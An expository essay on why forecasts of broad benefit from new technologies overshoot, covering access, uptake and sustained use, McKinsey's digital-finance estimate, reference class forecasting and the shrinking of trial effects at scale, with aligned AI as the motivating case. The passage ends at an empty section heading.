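# Why forecasts of broad benefit from new technology overshoot, and what this implies for aligned AI

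## What a technology can do and who gains from it

Forecasters often predict that a new technology will leave most people better off. When researchers later measure the gains, they frequently find them smaller than forecast, slower to arrive, or concentrated among people who were already doing well. This can happen even when the technology works exactly as intended, because people benefit only if they can get it, start using it, keep using it and end up better off than they would have been without it. How much of the expected gain is lost, and who misses out, depends on what happens at each of these steps.

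Four cases show that benefits can be lost at different points. Massive open online courses, which anyone can join, often for free, drew millions of enrolments, but most students did not finish. One Laptop per Child, a non-profit programme, supplied low-cost laptops to schoolchildren in poorer countries, but teaching in their schools stayed much the same. Mobile money, which lets people store and send money by phone, spread very widely in Kenya, but economists still disagree about how much it reduced poverty. Telemedicine, or medical care by video and telephone, was technically feasible long before it was widely used, because payment rules, clinical practice and patients' choices limited its use.

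The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* described a similar pattern for digital technology as a whole. The number of internet users rose from about 1 billion in 2005 to roughly 3.2 billion ten years later, but the hoped-for returns in growth, jobs and public services did not keep pace. The bank gave two reasons. Nearly 60 per cent of the world's people were still offline, and new risks, such as concentrated markets and polarised labour markets, offset some of the gains from being online. Connecting more people would solve only the first problem.

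### The steps between capability and benefit

A technology's capability is what it can do when it works as designed and people use it properly. Demonstrations and laboratory tests measure capability, but they don't show how many people will ever be able to use the technology.

Access means being able to obtain and afford a technology, including the power, connection and device it needs. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026 and that 2 billion do not. According to Wang's (2026) report on the same figures for the news agency Xinhua, *ITU: about 6.3 billion internet users worldwide in 2026*, 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. Lack of a signal can therefore account for roughly one in eight of the people offline. Lack of a phone is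 a larger obstacle. In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own one, compared with more than 95 per cent in high-income countries. Internet use is 32 per cent in low-income countries and 93 per cent in high-income countries.

Uptake is starting to use a technology, whether by enrolling, registering or making a first visit. Statistics do not always separate it clearly from access. According to GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's trade body, 96 per cent of the world's population live in areas with mobile internet coverage, but only 58 per cent use mobile internet on a device of their own. GSMA calls the difference the "usage gap". It includes people who lack access because they cannot afford a phone, as well as people who own a suitable phone but have not taken up mobile internet because they see no reason to go online.

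Sustained use means using a technology long enough or often enough for it to have its intended effect. Someone who enrols in a course and watches one lecture counts towards uptake but not sustained use.

The net effect is the change in a user's outcome compared with what would have happened without the technology. Measuring it requires a baseline. The *Annex I Glossary* to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's fourth assessment report defines a baseline as the reference from which analysts measure an alternative outcome, such as a scenario with no intervention. Without one, analysts can easily overstate or understate the effect. A student who takes an online course instead of an evening class gains only the difference between the two, however much the course taught. A disappointing trend also does not prove that a technology did nothing. Global productivity growth slowed while digital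 tools spread, but the World Bank's team argued that it slowed despite those tools, not because of them.

Finally, distributed benefit is the net gain broken down by who receives it. Two technologies with the same total net gain can distribute it very differently.

### How the losses multiply

An accounting identity ties these terms together:

B = N × a × u × k × e

Here B is the total benefit and N is the number of people the forecast covers. The share of them with access is a, the share of those with access who adopt the technology is u, and the share of adopters who keep using it is k. The average net effect per lasting user is e. The shares multiply because each is a fraction of the people who got through the previous step.

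Suppose a town has 1,000 people and a technology is worth 100 dollars a year to each person who keeps using it. If everyone did, the town would gain 100,000 dollars a year. But if 70 per cent of people have access (a = 0.7), half of those try it (u = 0.5), and 30 per cent of those who try it keep using it (k = 0.3), the town ends up with 105 lasting users and gains 10,500 dollars, just over a tenth of the possible total. Extending access to everyone would raise the gain only to 15,000 dollars. Doubling the share who keep using it, from 0.3 to 0.6, would instead raise the gain to 21,000 dollars, which is still only about a fifth of the possible total.

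Public health researchers worked out this arithmetic decades ago. Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, trace the idea to T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization, who in 1978 objected to judging a health service mainly by how many people it could reach. He also wanted to know whether people contacted the service, whether they kept using it and how good it was. In 1985 Peter Tugwell and colleagues in Canada, apparently unaware of Tanahashi's work, expressed the steps as conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a patient completes each step, given that they completed the one before. Multiplying these probabilities gives "effective coverage", the proportion of people in need who get the health gain. Karim and de Savigny found that studies often put it below 20 per cent for treatments whose efficacy exceeds 80 per cent. Small losses at each step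 compound into a large one, so if each of five steps keeps 80 per cent of patients, 33 per cent remain at the end.

*Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management* (Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues, 2015) estimated the chance that a malaria fever in a young child ends in a cure, for 43 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. It multiplied the share of fevers for which families seek care by the shares of patients who go to each kind of provider, receive each drug and complete the regimen, and then by the drug's cure rate. It lowered the cure rate to allow for resistance and for counterfeit or substandard medicines. The most commonly recommended drug combination fails in about 2 per cent of patients under controlled conditions, but the estimated share of fevers cured ranged from 8 per cent in the worst-performing country to 72 per cent in the best.

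Galactionova and colleagues assumed the same clinical efficacy, resistance and rate of counterfeiting everywhere, so that ninefold range comes entirely from differences in whether families seek care, where they go, which drug they get and whether the child finishes it. The figures for individual countries are less certain than the overall pattern, because they rely on parents' recall in household surveys and the team had to impute adherence for countries without data on it.

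The identity leaves out some real effects. It assigns no benefit to people who drop out, although someone who finishes half a course may well have learned something. Galactionova and colleagues likewise treated every incomplete course of drugs as a failure. The identity also ignores people who never use the technology. They may gain, as when treating malaria patients makes others less likely to be infected, or lose, as when automation removes their jobs.

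Changing one term can also change another. A subsidy that widens access may bring in people who are less likely to persist, and a payment service becomes more useful to each user as others join. A forecaster who changes one term and holds the rest fixed, as in the town above, is making an assumption that needs checking.

### Differences between groups

The same multiplication applies when one group does somewhat worse than another at every step. Suppose that the net effect is again 100 dollars a year for every lasting user, and compare a richer group with a poorer one:

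| | Access (a) | Uptake (u) | Sustained use (k) | Lasting users per 1,000 people | Gain per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer group | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 315 | $31.50 |
| Poorer group | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | $3.00 |

The richer group leads by no more than 2.5 to one at any single step, and by less than two to one in access, but it gains more than ten times as much per head. If the two groups are the same size, the richer one receives 91 per cent of the total gain.

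Health researchers have found the same tendency in practice, though the size of the gap varies. Tugwell and Robinson (2006) compared the poorest people with the least poor at every step of malaria treatment, and Karim and de Savigny, summarising that work, report that the drop from efficacy to effectiveness is much steeper for the poorest. *Systematic reviews and knowledge translation* reports that uptake and use of proven health interventions are at least 50 per cent lower in the poorest populations than in the richest within each country. The poorest also have less access to care, get less accurate diagnoses, see providers who follow guidelines less closely and adhere less to treatment. The World Bank found a larger gap in the use of online government services in the European Union. People in the top income fifth of the most connected member state were 45 times more likely to use them than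 people in the bottom fifth of the least connected one. That figure compares extremes across countries as well as incomes, so it overstates the gap within a typical country.

The table uses the same gain per lasting user for both groups, but the gain could be larger in either one. Poorer people may have more to gain, as Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, argued about communication and information in his foreword to the 2016 report. In the invented example, though, a lasting user in the poorer group would need to gain more than ten times as much as one in the richer group for the two groups to gain equally.

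Poorer users may also gain less because they more often lack complements. A complement is something a technology needs to produce its benefit, such as a trained teacher or, for mobile money, an agent who exchanges electronic balances for cash. The World Bank used the term "analog complements" more broadly, to mean rules that keep markets competitive, workers' skills and accountable institutions. In one of its examples, software that monitors whether teachers turn up can improve learning, but not in a school system that lacks accountability.

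### Overshoot, predictions and potential

A forecast can overshoot on the size of the gain, its speed or its breadth, meaning how widely the gain is shared. Suppose someone forecasts that the town of 1,000 will gain 50,000 dollars a year within five years, shared evenly. If the town gains only 10,500 dollars a year, the forecast overshot on size. If the full 50,000 arrives but takes twenty years, the forecast overshot on speed. Errors of speed usually concern diffusion, the spread of a technology's use among people, firms and countries over time. If the full amount arrives on schedule but nine-tenths of it goes to the richer half of the town, the forecast overshot only on breadth.

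A single forecast can fail in all of these ways. The World Bank wrote in 2016 that the benefits of digital technology had "lagged behind" its use, and that their aggregate impact had "fallen short" and was "unevenly distributed". Many forecasts are too vague to judge this way because they name no date or population.

Some figures that look like failed forecasts are potential estimates, which state what people could gain if certain conditions held, usually near-full adoption. A prediction states what its author expects to happen. For the invented town, 100,000 dollars is a correct potential estimate, while a well-informed forecaster would predict 10,500. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) gives a real potential estimate that closing the usage gap would add 3.5 trillion dollars to gross domestic product over the eight years from 2023 to 2030. GSMA did not predict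 that the gap would close, so its estimate may be sound even if the money fails to appear. When the report came out, 38 per cent of the world's population were still in the gap.

Climate researchers, who deal in such figures constantly, have separate names for several kinds. The IPCC distinguishes four levels of potential for cutting emissions:

- Physical potential is the theoretical upper limit.
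- Technical potential is what already demonstrated technologies and practices could achieve, with no explicit reference to cost.
- Economic potential is the part that would be cost-effective for society at a given carbon price.
- Market potential is what analysts might expect under forecast market conditions, with the policies in place at the time.

Of the four kinds of potential, only market potential comes close to a prediction, and a reader who sees the word "potential" alone cannot tell which kind a number represents. The IPCC adds in the *Annex I Glossary* to its sixth assessment that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts". But according to a glossary on the World Bank's climate portal, a projection becomes a prediction once someone labels it "most likely".

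### The claim about aligned AI

Aligned AI is AI that reliably acts as its developers and users intend, within the limits set for it. Alignment researchers concentrate on the system itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for instance, divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining a system's purpose, building the system, and assessing whether it works as specified. A system could pass every such assessment and still have very few users.

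The claim at issue is that if developers align AI, most people in both poorer and richer groups will be better off overall, even without policies designed to spread the gains. They would benefit from using AI themselves or from other people's use of it.

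## How estimates of potential become forecasts

An estimate of potential can become a forecast through repetition, because the headline figure is easier to repeat than its conditions. One much-quoted estimate was for digital finance, which means financial services delivered by phone, internet or card. Its target year was 2025, so we can now check part of it.

In *Digital Finance for All*, Manyika, Lund and colleagues (2016) at the consulting firm McKinsey calculated that widespread use of digital finance could raise the yearly gross domestic product (GDP) of emerging economies by 3.7 trillion dollars, or 6 per cent, by 2025. It could also create 95 million jobs and give 1.6 billion people access to a financial account. They asked readers to treat the analysis "not as a forecast of what will happen" but as a measure of the opportunity.

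### The scenario behind the figure

The 3.7 trillion dollars is the difference in combined GDP between two hypothetical scenarios for 2025. For the baseline, the team used growth forecasts from IHS and Oxford Economics, which implied 61.7 trillion dollars. With much wider use of digital finance, the team's model gave 65.5 trillion.

That second version depends on very high adoption. Manyika and colleagues assumed that the share of adults with an account at a bank or mobile-money provider would rise from 55 per cent in 2014 to 91 per cent, the average for high-income countries. They also assumed that governments would make and receive every payment digitally, and that digital payments of all kinds would reach 25 to 50 per cent of transactions, including in Ethiopia, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, where they started below 1 per cent. In the executive summary they described this pace as that of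 the top quarter of developed countries, but in the technical appendix they used the top tenth of the changes observed in 44 countries between 2007 and 2014. They called the goals "ambitious, but achievable".

About 64 per cent of the gain comes from higher productivity, as businesses and banks spend less on handling cash and governments lose less money to theft and corruption. Another 33 per cent comes from investment, as people move savings out of cash, gold and livestock into accounts and banks lend that money out. The remaining 3 per cent comes from people working during hours they would otherwise have spent travelling to a bank or queuing.

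The team modelled seven countries in detail and extended the results to 152 others. They sorted these into three groups by income, account ownership and phone access, then gave each country the average result of the modelled countries in its group. Every country in the lowest group therefore received the average of Ethiopia and Pakistan. The team estimated jobs by applying the past relationship between growth and employment to the extra GDP. An overestimate of the extra GDP would therefore also inflate the figure of 95 million jobs, so the jobs figure doesn't independently support the GDP figure.

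Manyika and colleagues also named three preconditions, which they called "building blocks":

- Countries need digital infrastructure, including affordable phones, a national payment system and widely held identity documents.
- Regulators need to let new providers compete while protecting customers and the stability of the financial system.
- Providers need to offer products that people prefer to cash and informal saving.

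Pakistan illustrated the last of these. It had solid infrastructure and regulation, but just over 1 per cent of its adults used mobile-money accounts.

### How the conditions fell away

The McKinsey Global Institute's own web summary, *How digital finance could boost growth in emerging economies*, kept the phrase "widespread adoption" and all three preconditions but omitted the warning that the figure was not a forecast. In a commentary for Fortune, *What Digital Finance Means For Emerging Economies*, Manyika and Voorhies (2016) listed the infrastructure and regulation that countries would need and called financial inclusion "far from inevitable". They did not mention that the figure assumed that 91 per cent of adults would have accounts and that government payments would be fully digital.

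Shorter accounts had less room for conditions. MFW4A's *Fintech could bring $3.7 trillion boost to emerging economies* (2016) reduced them to one clause, that the growth could come if governments increased the availability and use of financial technology. Euromoney's *Financial inclusion*, a trade press article, gave no preconditions and called the figure "a conservative estimate". That description had some basis. Manyika and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated the gain because they left out effects such as better education and health care, but leaving out those benefits does not make the assumptions about adoption cautious.

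Campaigners for digital payments went furthest. The Better Than Cash Alliance, a partnership based at the United Nations, called the figures "projections" in an announcement carried by MyJoyOnline, and its managing director added that a digital economy "will drive inclusive growth". In an opinion piece for the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, Jason Lamb of the Gates Foundation wrote that digital finance can create a 3.7-trillion-dollar rise in GDP. He concluded that there was no longer any doubt that bringing everyone into the economy makes everyone better off. Lamb had listed the three preconditions earlier in the piece, but he did not make his conclusion conditional on them.

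### What had happened by 2024

The best available check on the number of new account holders is the Global Findex, the World Bank's survey of how adults use financial services. Its latest round was in 2024, one year before the target year.

| | 2014 | McKinsey scenario for 2025 | Findex, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with an account, developing countries | 55% | 91% | 75% |
| Adults with an account, India | 53% | 91% | 90% |
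| Adults with an account, China | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Government payments | not given for all countries | 100% of payments digital | 73% of recipients paid into an account |

The 2024 figures come from FinDev Gateway's *The Tracks Are Laid, Now We Need More Traffic* (2025), except India's, which is in the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), and China's, which is in FinDev Gateway's *Financial Inclusion*.

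Account ownership rose by 20 percentage points, compared with the 36 that the scenario required. The shortfall looks smaller when measured in people. The World Bank reports that 4 billion adults in low- and middle-income countries own a mobile phone and, in *The Global Findex 2025*, that this is 84 per cent of all adults there. That implies about 4.8 billion adults, of whom roughly 3.6 billion have accounts. Manyika and colleagues counted 2.4 billion account holders in 2014, so the increase is about 1.2 billion, or three-quarters of the scenario's 1.6 billion. But part of that increase comes from population growth, and McKinsey based its 1.6 billion on the 2014 population. On that basis, the 20-point rise equals about 0.9 billion people, a little over half of the scenario's figure. Both calculations are approximate because McKinsey and the World Bank group countries differently.

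Digital finance may not have caused all of the growth in accounts. The World Bank's *Digital technology is unlocking financial inclusion* attributes much of it to mobile money, but some people would have opened accounts anyway as incomes rose. Government policy and employers' choices also mattered. According to FinDev Gateway, about 43 per cent of adults in low- and middle-income countries opened their first account to receive a wage or a government payment.

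Many accounts are also rarely used. In the same countries, only 62 per cent of adults made or received a digital payment in the past year. India almost reached its target for account ownership, but *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 per cent of its account owners had no active account, compared with an average of 4 per cent in other developing countries. In every region, the most common reason for not paying shops digitally was that people were used to paying in cash. Manyika and colleagues had identified the same problem in Pakistan.

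The GDP figure is much harder to check. National accounts record what an economy produced, not what it would have produced without digital finance. In the McKinsey model, GDP grows by about 6.4 per cent a year in the baseline and 6.9 per cent in the digital finance scenario. Exchange rates, commodity prices and the pandemic all moved growth by more than that half-point, so researchers could learn almost nothing about digital finance from whether the 2025 total was above or below 65.5 trillion dollars. Countries also fell short of the assumed adoption, so even a perfect measurement of the gain would not test the original estimate. Researchers can instead study the separate channels, such as how much time people save or whether new account holders invest more, though the evidence on mobile money's effects on households, for example, is still in dispute.

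### Why such estimates run high

The most obvious source of upward error is the assumption of near-full adoption, because anyone who treats the result as a prediction is also predicting that adoption. The estimated gain from the investment channel was about 1.2 trillion dollars. If that gain had grown in proportion to account ownership, the actual 20-point rise would have produced about 0.7 trillion, even if the rest of the model was correct. McKinsey's 2020 estimate of how much American health care could move to telehealth likewise covered what was possible, not what patients and doctors would do.

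Analysts can also count gross gains as if they were net. Manyika and colleagues did subtract some costs, including about 11 dollars to sign up each new customer and 4 cents to process each digital transaction. In Ethiopia and Pakistan, these costs made accounts more expensive for banks overall. The team was more generous in assuming that fully digital government payments would eliminate all leakage, since officials can also steal through digital systems, for example by registering false recipients. Stopping leakage also partly just transfers money from corrupt officials to the treasury, and output rises only if the government puts that money to better use.

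The deposits raise a similar problem. The team assumed that newly banked households would deposit as much as existing customers in the same wealth bracket. People with more to deposit probably opened accounts first, so later arrivals are likely to bring less. Some of the savings they move may also have already financed a neighbour's business through an informal savings club. These assumptions matter a great deal for India, where the investment channel supplied 6.8 percentage points of the 11.8 per cent gain in GDP.

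Promoters have their own reasons to prefer large figures. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Mads Borup and colleagues, describes expectations as "performative", meaning that promises about a technology help to bring it about by attracting money, recruiting allies and assigning tasks that people then try to fulfil. The digital finance report fits this description closely. Manyika and colleagues hoped that their estimate would "inspire governments and the private sector", and one of them said that it put a "size on the prize", according to Devex's *Why new data on financial inclusion makes Melinda Gates want to stand*. Lamb recalled that early findings he presented to AFI's members had "ignited their resolve".

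This does not show that anyone inflated the numbers. McKinsey's partners paid for the research, and the team stated that no outside body commissioned it, although Gates Foundation staff contributed and the foundation co-hosted the launch. A promise can also become partly true by persuading governments to build payment systems they would otherwise have put off. Sociologists have mostly used case studies, which provide good evidence that promises mobilise support but little evidence of how much they exaggerate on average.

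The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a related explanation in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. He found that the people who produced technical knowledge were often less sure of it than committed users who had not seen how it was made. He called this the "certainty trough". It would explain why a trade journalist might be more confident in a figure than the economists who calculated it, but it explains Lamb less well, because he had contributed to the report.

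People who run projects tend to be optimistic even when they have nothing to sell. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction: Biases and Corrective Procedures* (1979). They argued that planners work from the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they still predicted only 49 days on average.

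The planning fallacy probably explains little about the McKinsey model itself. Buehler and colleagues found that people did not show this bias when predicting other people's tasks, and tended to be too pessimistic instead. The McKinsey team was likewise estimating what other people might do. Ministers or banks that adopt the scenario as their own ten-year plan are more likely to commit the fallacy.

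Finally, the highest estimate tends to attract the most attention. This creates an upward bias even if every estimate is honest and correct on average. Suppose digital finance would really add 4 per cent to GDP, and ten teams produce independent estimates with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Their average will be close to 4 per cent, but the highest of the ten will average about 5.5 per cent. James Smith and Robert Winkler analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is not clear that the effect applies to the 3.7 trillion dollars, since Manyika and colleagues reported that their result agreed with the few other estimates then available. But larger figures have appeared since. FinDev Gateway's 2025 article cites a United Nations Development Programme estimate that universal use of digital payments could raise GDP by "up to one-third".

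### Reference class forecasting

As a remedy, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters first set aside the details of the plan and find out how a group of similar past cases turned out. Kahneman later called this the "outside view". In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he described a team he belonged to that expected to finish a school curriculum in about two years. A colleague then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team continued anyway and took eight years to finish.

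The forecaster next adjusts the original prediction towards the average of the group, which is the reference class:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (original forecast − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past forecasts of this kind and their outcomes, assuming both vary by similar amounts. Suppose a promoter expects 80 per cent of adults to adopt a payment service, similar services have averaged 30 per cent, and r is 0.4. The corrected forecast is 30 + 0.4 × (80 − 30), or 50 per cent. If past forecasts had no predictive value, r would be zero and the forecaster would use the average.

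Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a routine procedure. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes its first use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of 255 million pounds and added a contingency that brought the total to about 320 million. Data from past rail projects suggested adding 57 per cent to the base cost to have an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget, which gave 400 million. The line that opened in 2014, along much of the same route, cost about 776 million. The scope had changed by then, so the comparison is loose, but the corrected estimate was closer than the promoters' and still only about half the final cost.

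Broader evidence on reference class forecasting is more encouraging. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with standard techniques on data from real projects and found that it forecast both cost and duration most accurately. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reported that brief training improved volunteers' forecasts of world events by 6 to 11 per cent, but the training also covered other techniques, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from using reference classes. Neither result concerns the economic benefits of a new technology, for which there are far fewer past cases and no agreed way to measure the outcome.

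The method's weak point is the choice of class. Every case belongs to many classes with different averages. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century. The cases in a narrow class are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, so their average is less reliable. For mobile money in 2016, a promoter could justify either optimism or caution by choosing between two precedents in the McKinsey report alone. In Kenya, M-Pesa reached 40 per cent of adults within three years, while in Pakistan uptake had barely passed 1 per cent.

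Even past cases can support an optimistic scenario. The McKinsey team based its pace for the spread of digital payments on the top tenth of the historical record. That is a reasonable way to estimate what is achievable, but a prediction should start from the median country and take into account the whole range of results, including countries where digital payments had hardly grown.

### Amara's law

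People who defend an overdue forecast often cite Amara's law, which holds that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had already quoted a similar "modern maxim" in *Libraries of the Future* (1965), that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten.

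Amara's law holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Despite its name, it is a saying and not an established regularity. Its supporters point to electric motors and computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. Those histories show that gains can arrive late, but not that forecasters had underestimated them. To test the saying, researchers would need short-range and long-range forecasts by the same people about the same technologies, including ones that failed, with specific dates and quantities. Existing studies of forecast accuracy mostly test whether predictions came true, not whether short-range forecasts were too high and long-range ones too low.

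The saying also has clear exceptions. In the early 1970s the United States Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but that year it had just over 100. The forecast was too high even though it looked more than 25 years ahead. Such cases are easy to forget because people tend to apply the saying to technologies that eventually succeeded.

The saying also gives no dates for the short run or the long run, so no disappointing result can count against it. A supporter of digital finance could argue that the missing accounts and the extra GDP will still come. They may, but supporting that forecast would take evidence about phones, prices and cash habits, which the saying doesn't provide.

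## Why trial results shrink in large programmes

Randomised controlled trials can give forecasters firmer evidence than assumed adoption rates. Researchers decide by lottery which people, schools or towns receive a programme, then compare average outcomes between the two groups to estimate its net effect. The lottery makes the estimate trustworthy for the people in the trial, but a national programme reaches other people through other staff, and it may change prices and job markets that a small trial doesn't affect. Many trials also enrol only people who already have access and have agreed to take part, so they provide little evidence about access or uptake.

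### Favourable sites and willing participants

Suppose one person in five would volunteer for a training course, and that volunteers would gain 1,000 dollars a year from it on average, while everyone else would gain 200. A trial among volunteers would correctly find a gain of 1,000 dollars, but a programme that enrolled everyone would produce an average gain of 360 dollars.

Organisations volunteer for trials too. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, notes that evaluators of an American job-training programme approached 200 centres, and 16 eventually agreed to a trial. He tested whether such selection matters by studying Opower, a company that mails households tips for saving energy and a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013 Opower had started 111 randomised trials with 58 electric utilities, covering 8.6 million households. The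 letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6 per cent of recipients opted out in the first year, so results varied mostly because the places and households differed.

In the first ten trials the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent over the first year. In the next 101 the average was 1.26 per cent. Allcott checked whether detailed data on the first ten sites could have predicted the drop, adjusting for differences in household characteristics in two ways. One adjustment left the prediction at about 1.7 per cent. The other raised it to 1.9, mainly because more homes at the later sites had electric heating, and homes with electric heating tend to save more. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by 560 to 920 million dollars.

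The early sites differed from later ones in ways that household data did not capture. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with heavy users, who had more to cut, and added other customers later. Investor-owned utilities tended to join late and saw smaller effects.

Predicting from trial sites to other sites requires the following condition to hold among otherwise similar people:

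E[τ | D = 1] = E[τ | D = 0]

Here τ is the average effect at a site, and D is 1 for sites that held a trial and 0 for the rest. Site-selection bias occurs when the average τ differs between these two groups. Running more trials averages out chance differences between sites, but the bias remains if favourable sites keep volunteering first. Companies that let researchers test AI tools on their staff may be unrepresentative in the same way.

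Allcott thought it reasonable for utilities to start with their most responsive customers, since this gives the best return on a limited budget. He also still considered trials useful, because trials at other sites predicted a site's effect better than non-randomised estimates from the site itself. The mistake was to treat early results as typical. Press reports credited Opower with consistent savings of around 2 per cent, and a McKinsey study estimated that behaviour-based conservation could save 16 to 20 per cent of household energy use. That estimate covered more than letters, but the best of the 111 trials saved 2.63 per cent.

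### Skilled staff and capable organisations

Trials need partners who can follow a protocol, and such partners may also deliver the programme unusually well. Allcott cites two large 1990s trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues later showed that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

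American hospitals that host trials are generally larger, perform more surgery and have more advanced equipment than those that do not. Their death rates for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia are lower, but their rates of surgical complications are higher, perhaps because they treat sicker patients.

A programme's effect may depend on who employs the staff as well as on how skilled they are. Allcott gives the example of teachers on short-term contracts, citing a trial in Kenya in which Bold and colleagues compared teachers working for a charity with teachers working for the government.

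### Publication of the largest effects

A forecaster who reads every published trial may still get a distorted picture, because researchers and journals tend to leave disappointing results unpublished. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) measured this distortion for nudges, which are light-touch changes such as reminders and simpler letters that steer people's choices without banning options or significantly changing financial incentives. They compared published trials from two earlier reviews with the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes, one for federal agencies and the other mainly for cities. They included only randomised trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got vaccinated.

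| | Published trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median size of a treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect, percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median effect, percentage points | 4.1 | 0.5 |

Small trials make selective publication far more damaging. The median published nudge trial could detect an effect of 6.3 points with 80 per cent probability. That implies a standard error of about 2.25 points, so a result had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 2 points, only about one such trial in seven would produce a significant result, and those results would average about 5.6 points. A reader who saw only those results would think the nudge was almost three times as effective as it was. The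 median nudge-unit trial could detect an effect of 0.8 points, so it would almost always detect a 2-point effect and measure it fairly accurately.

DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published. Correcting for this lowered the average published effect from 8.7 to 3.9 points, which accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the gap between the two groups. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves. More than a quarter of the published nudges involved in-person contact, for instance, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those from the nudge units, which relied on emails, letters and postcards.

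The exact split is uncertain. The corrected figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 7.6 points. In an earlier version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap. The nudge units also did not repeat the published nudges exactly, so the comparison does not show how much the effect of any particular nudge shrank when a government adopted it.

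Academic involvement explained little, since federal trials with a university researcher on the team had an average effect of 1.0 point, no higher than federal trials as a whole. But the nudge units reported having to compromise more on their ideal design than academics did, and a government expanding a programme is likely to face similar constraints.

### Rising costs

A trial can usually hire 20 good tutors at the going wage, but a national programme that needs 20,000 may have to pay more or accept weaker candidates. If pay has to rise from $30,000 to $45,000, the same budget hires only two-thirds as many tutors, even if each is as effective as before.

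California ran into this problem after 1996, when it paid schools to reduce class sizes in the early grades. Smaller classes had raised test scores in a large randomised trial in Tennessee. But California's schools had to hire many new teachers at once, and the share of teachers without experience or full certification rose. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (2009), by Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin, found that smaller classes helped, but that the influx of inexperienced teachers offset part of the gain.

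With software and messages, the cost per person often falls as a programme grows. DellaVigna and Linos put the marginal cost of a typical nudge at or near zero, so even an effect of 1.4 percentage points can be worth having. If a letter goes to a million people, an effect of that size means 14,000 more of them act. Costs are more likely to rise when a technology depends on other inputs, such as trained teachers or repair staff, which a supplier cannot copy as cheaply as software.

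### Effects that cancel out

Some people benefit from a programme only because others lose. If coaching helps one applicant get a job that another would otherwise have got, a trial comparing the two will show a gain even though total employment has not changed. If every applicant were coached, the coaching would give none of them an advantage.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), by Bruno Crépon and colleagues, tested whether helping some jobseekers find work harms others. The trial offered job-placement help to educated young jobseekers in France. It randomly varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all, and then chose individuals at random. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains faded, and they came partly at the expense of jobseekers who had received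 no offer, especially where jobs were scarce. A conventional trial would have counted those jobseekers' losses as part of the programme's benefit.

Nudges can cancel out in a milder way. If a pharmacy's reminder persuades people to get vaccinated there instead of at their doctor's, the pharmacy records an increase but no more people are vaccinated. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines how such substitution and people's motivation before the nudge influence whether nudges work at scale. DellaVigna and Linos did not study economy-wide effects, so their comparison cannot show how much of a trial's gain is lost this way.

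Wider effects can also add to the benefit. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied biometric payment cards for a rural employment scheme in India. The government introduced the cards in random order across 157 sub-districts, which had an average of 62,500 residents each. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023) reported that beneficiary households' earnings rose by 14 per cent. About 86 per cent of the income gain came from outside the scheme, as private wages and employment rose. A trial comparing neighbours in the same labour market would have missed much of that gain.

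### How well people predict trial results

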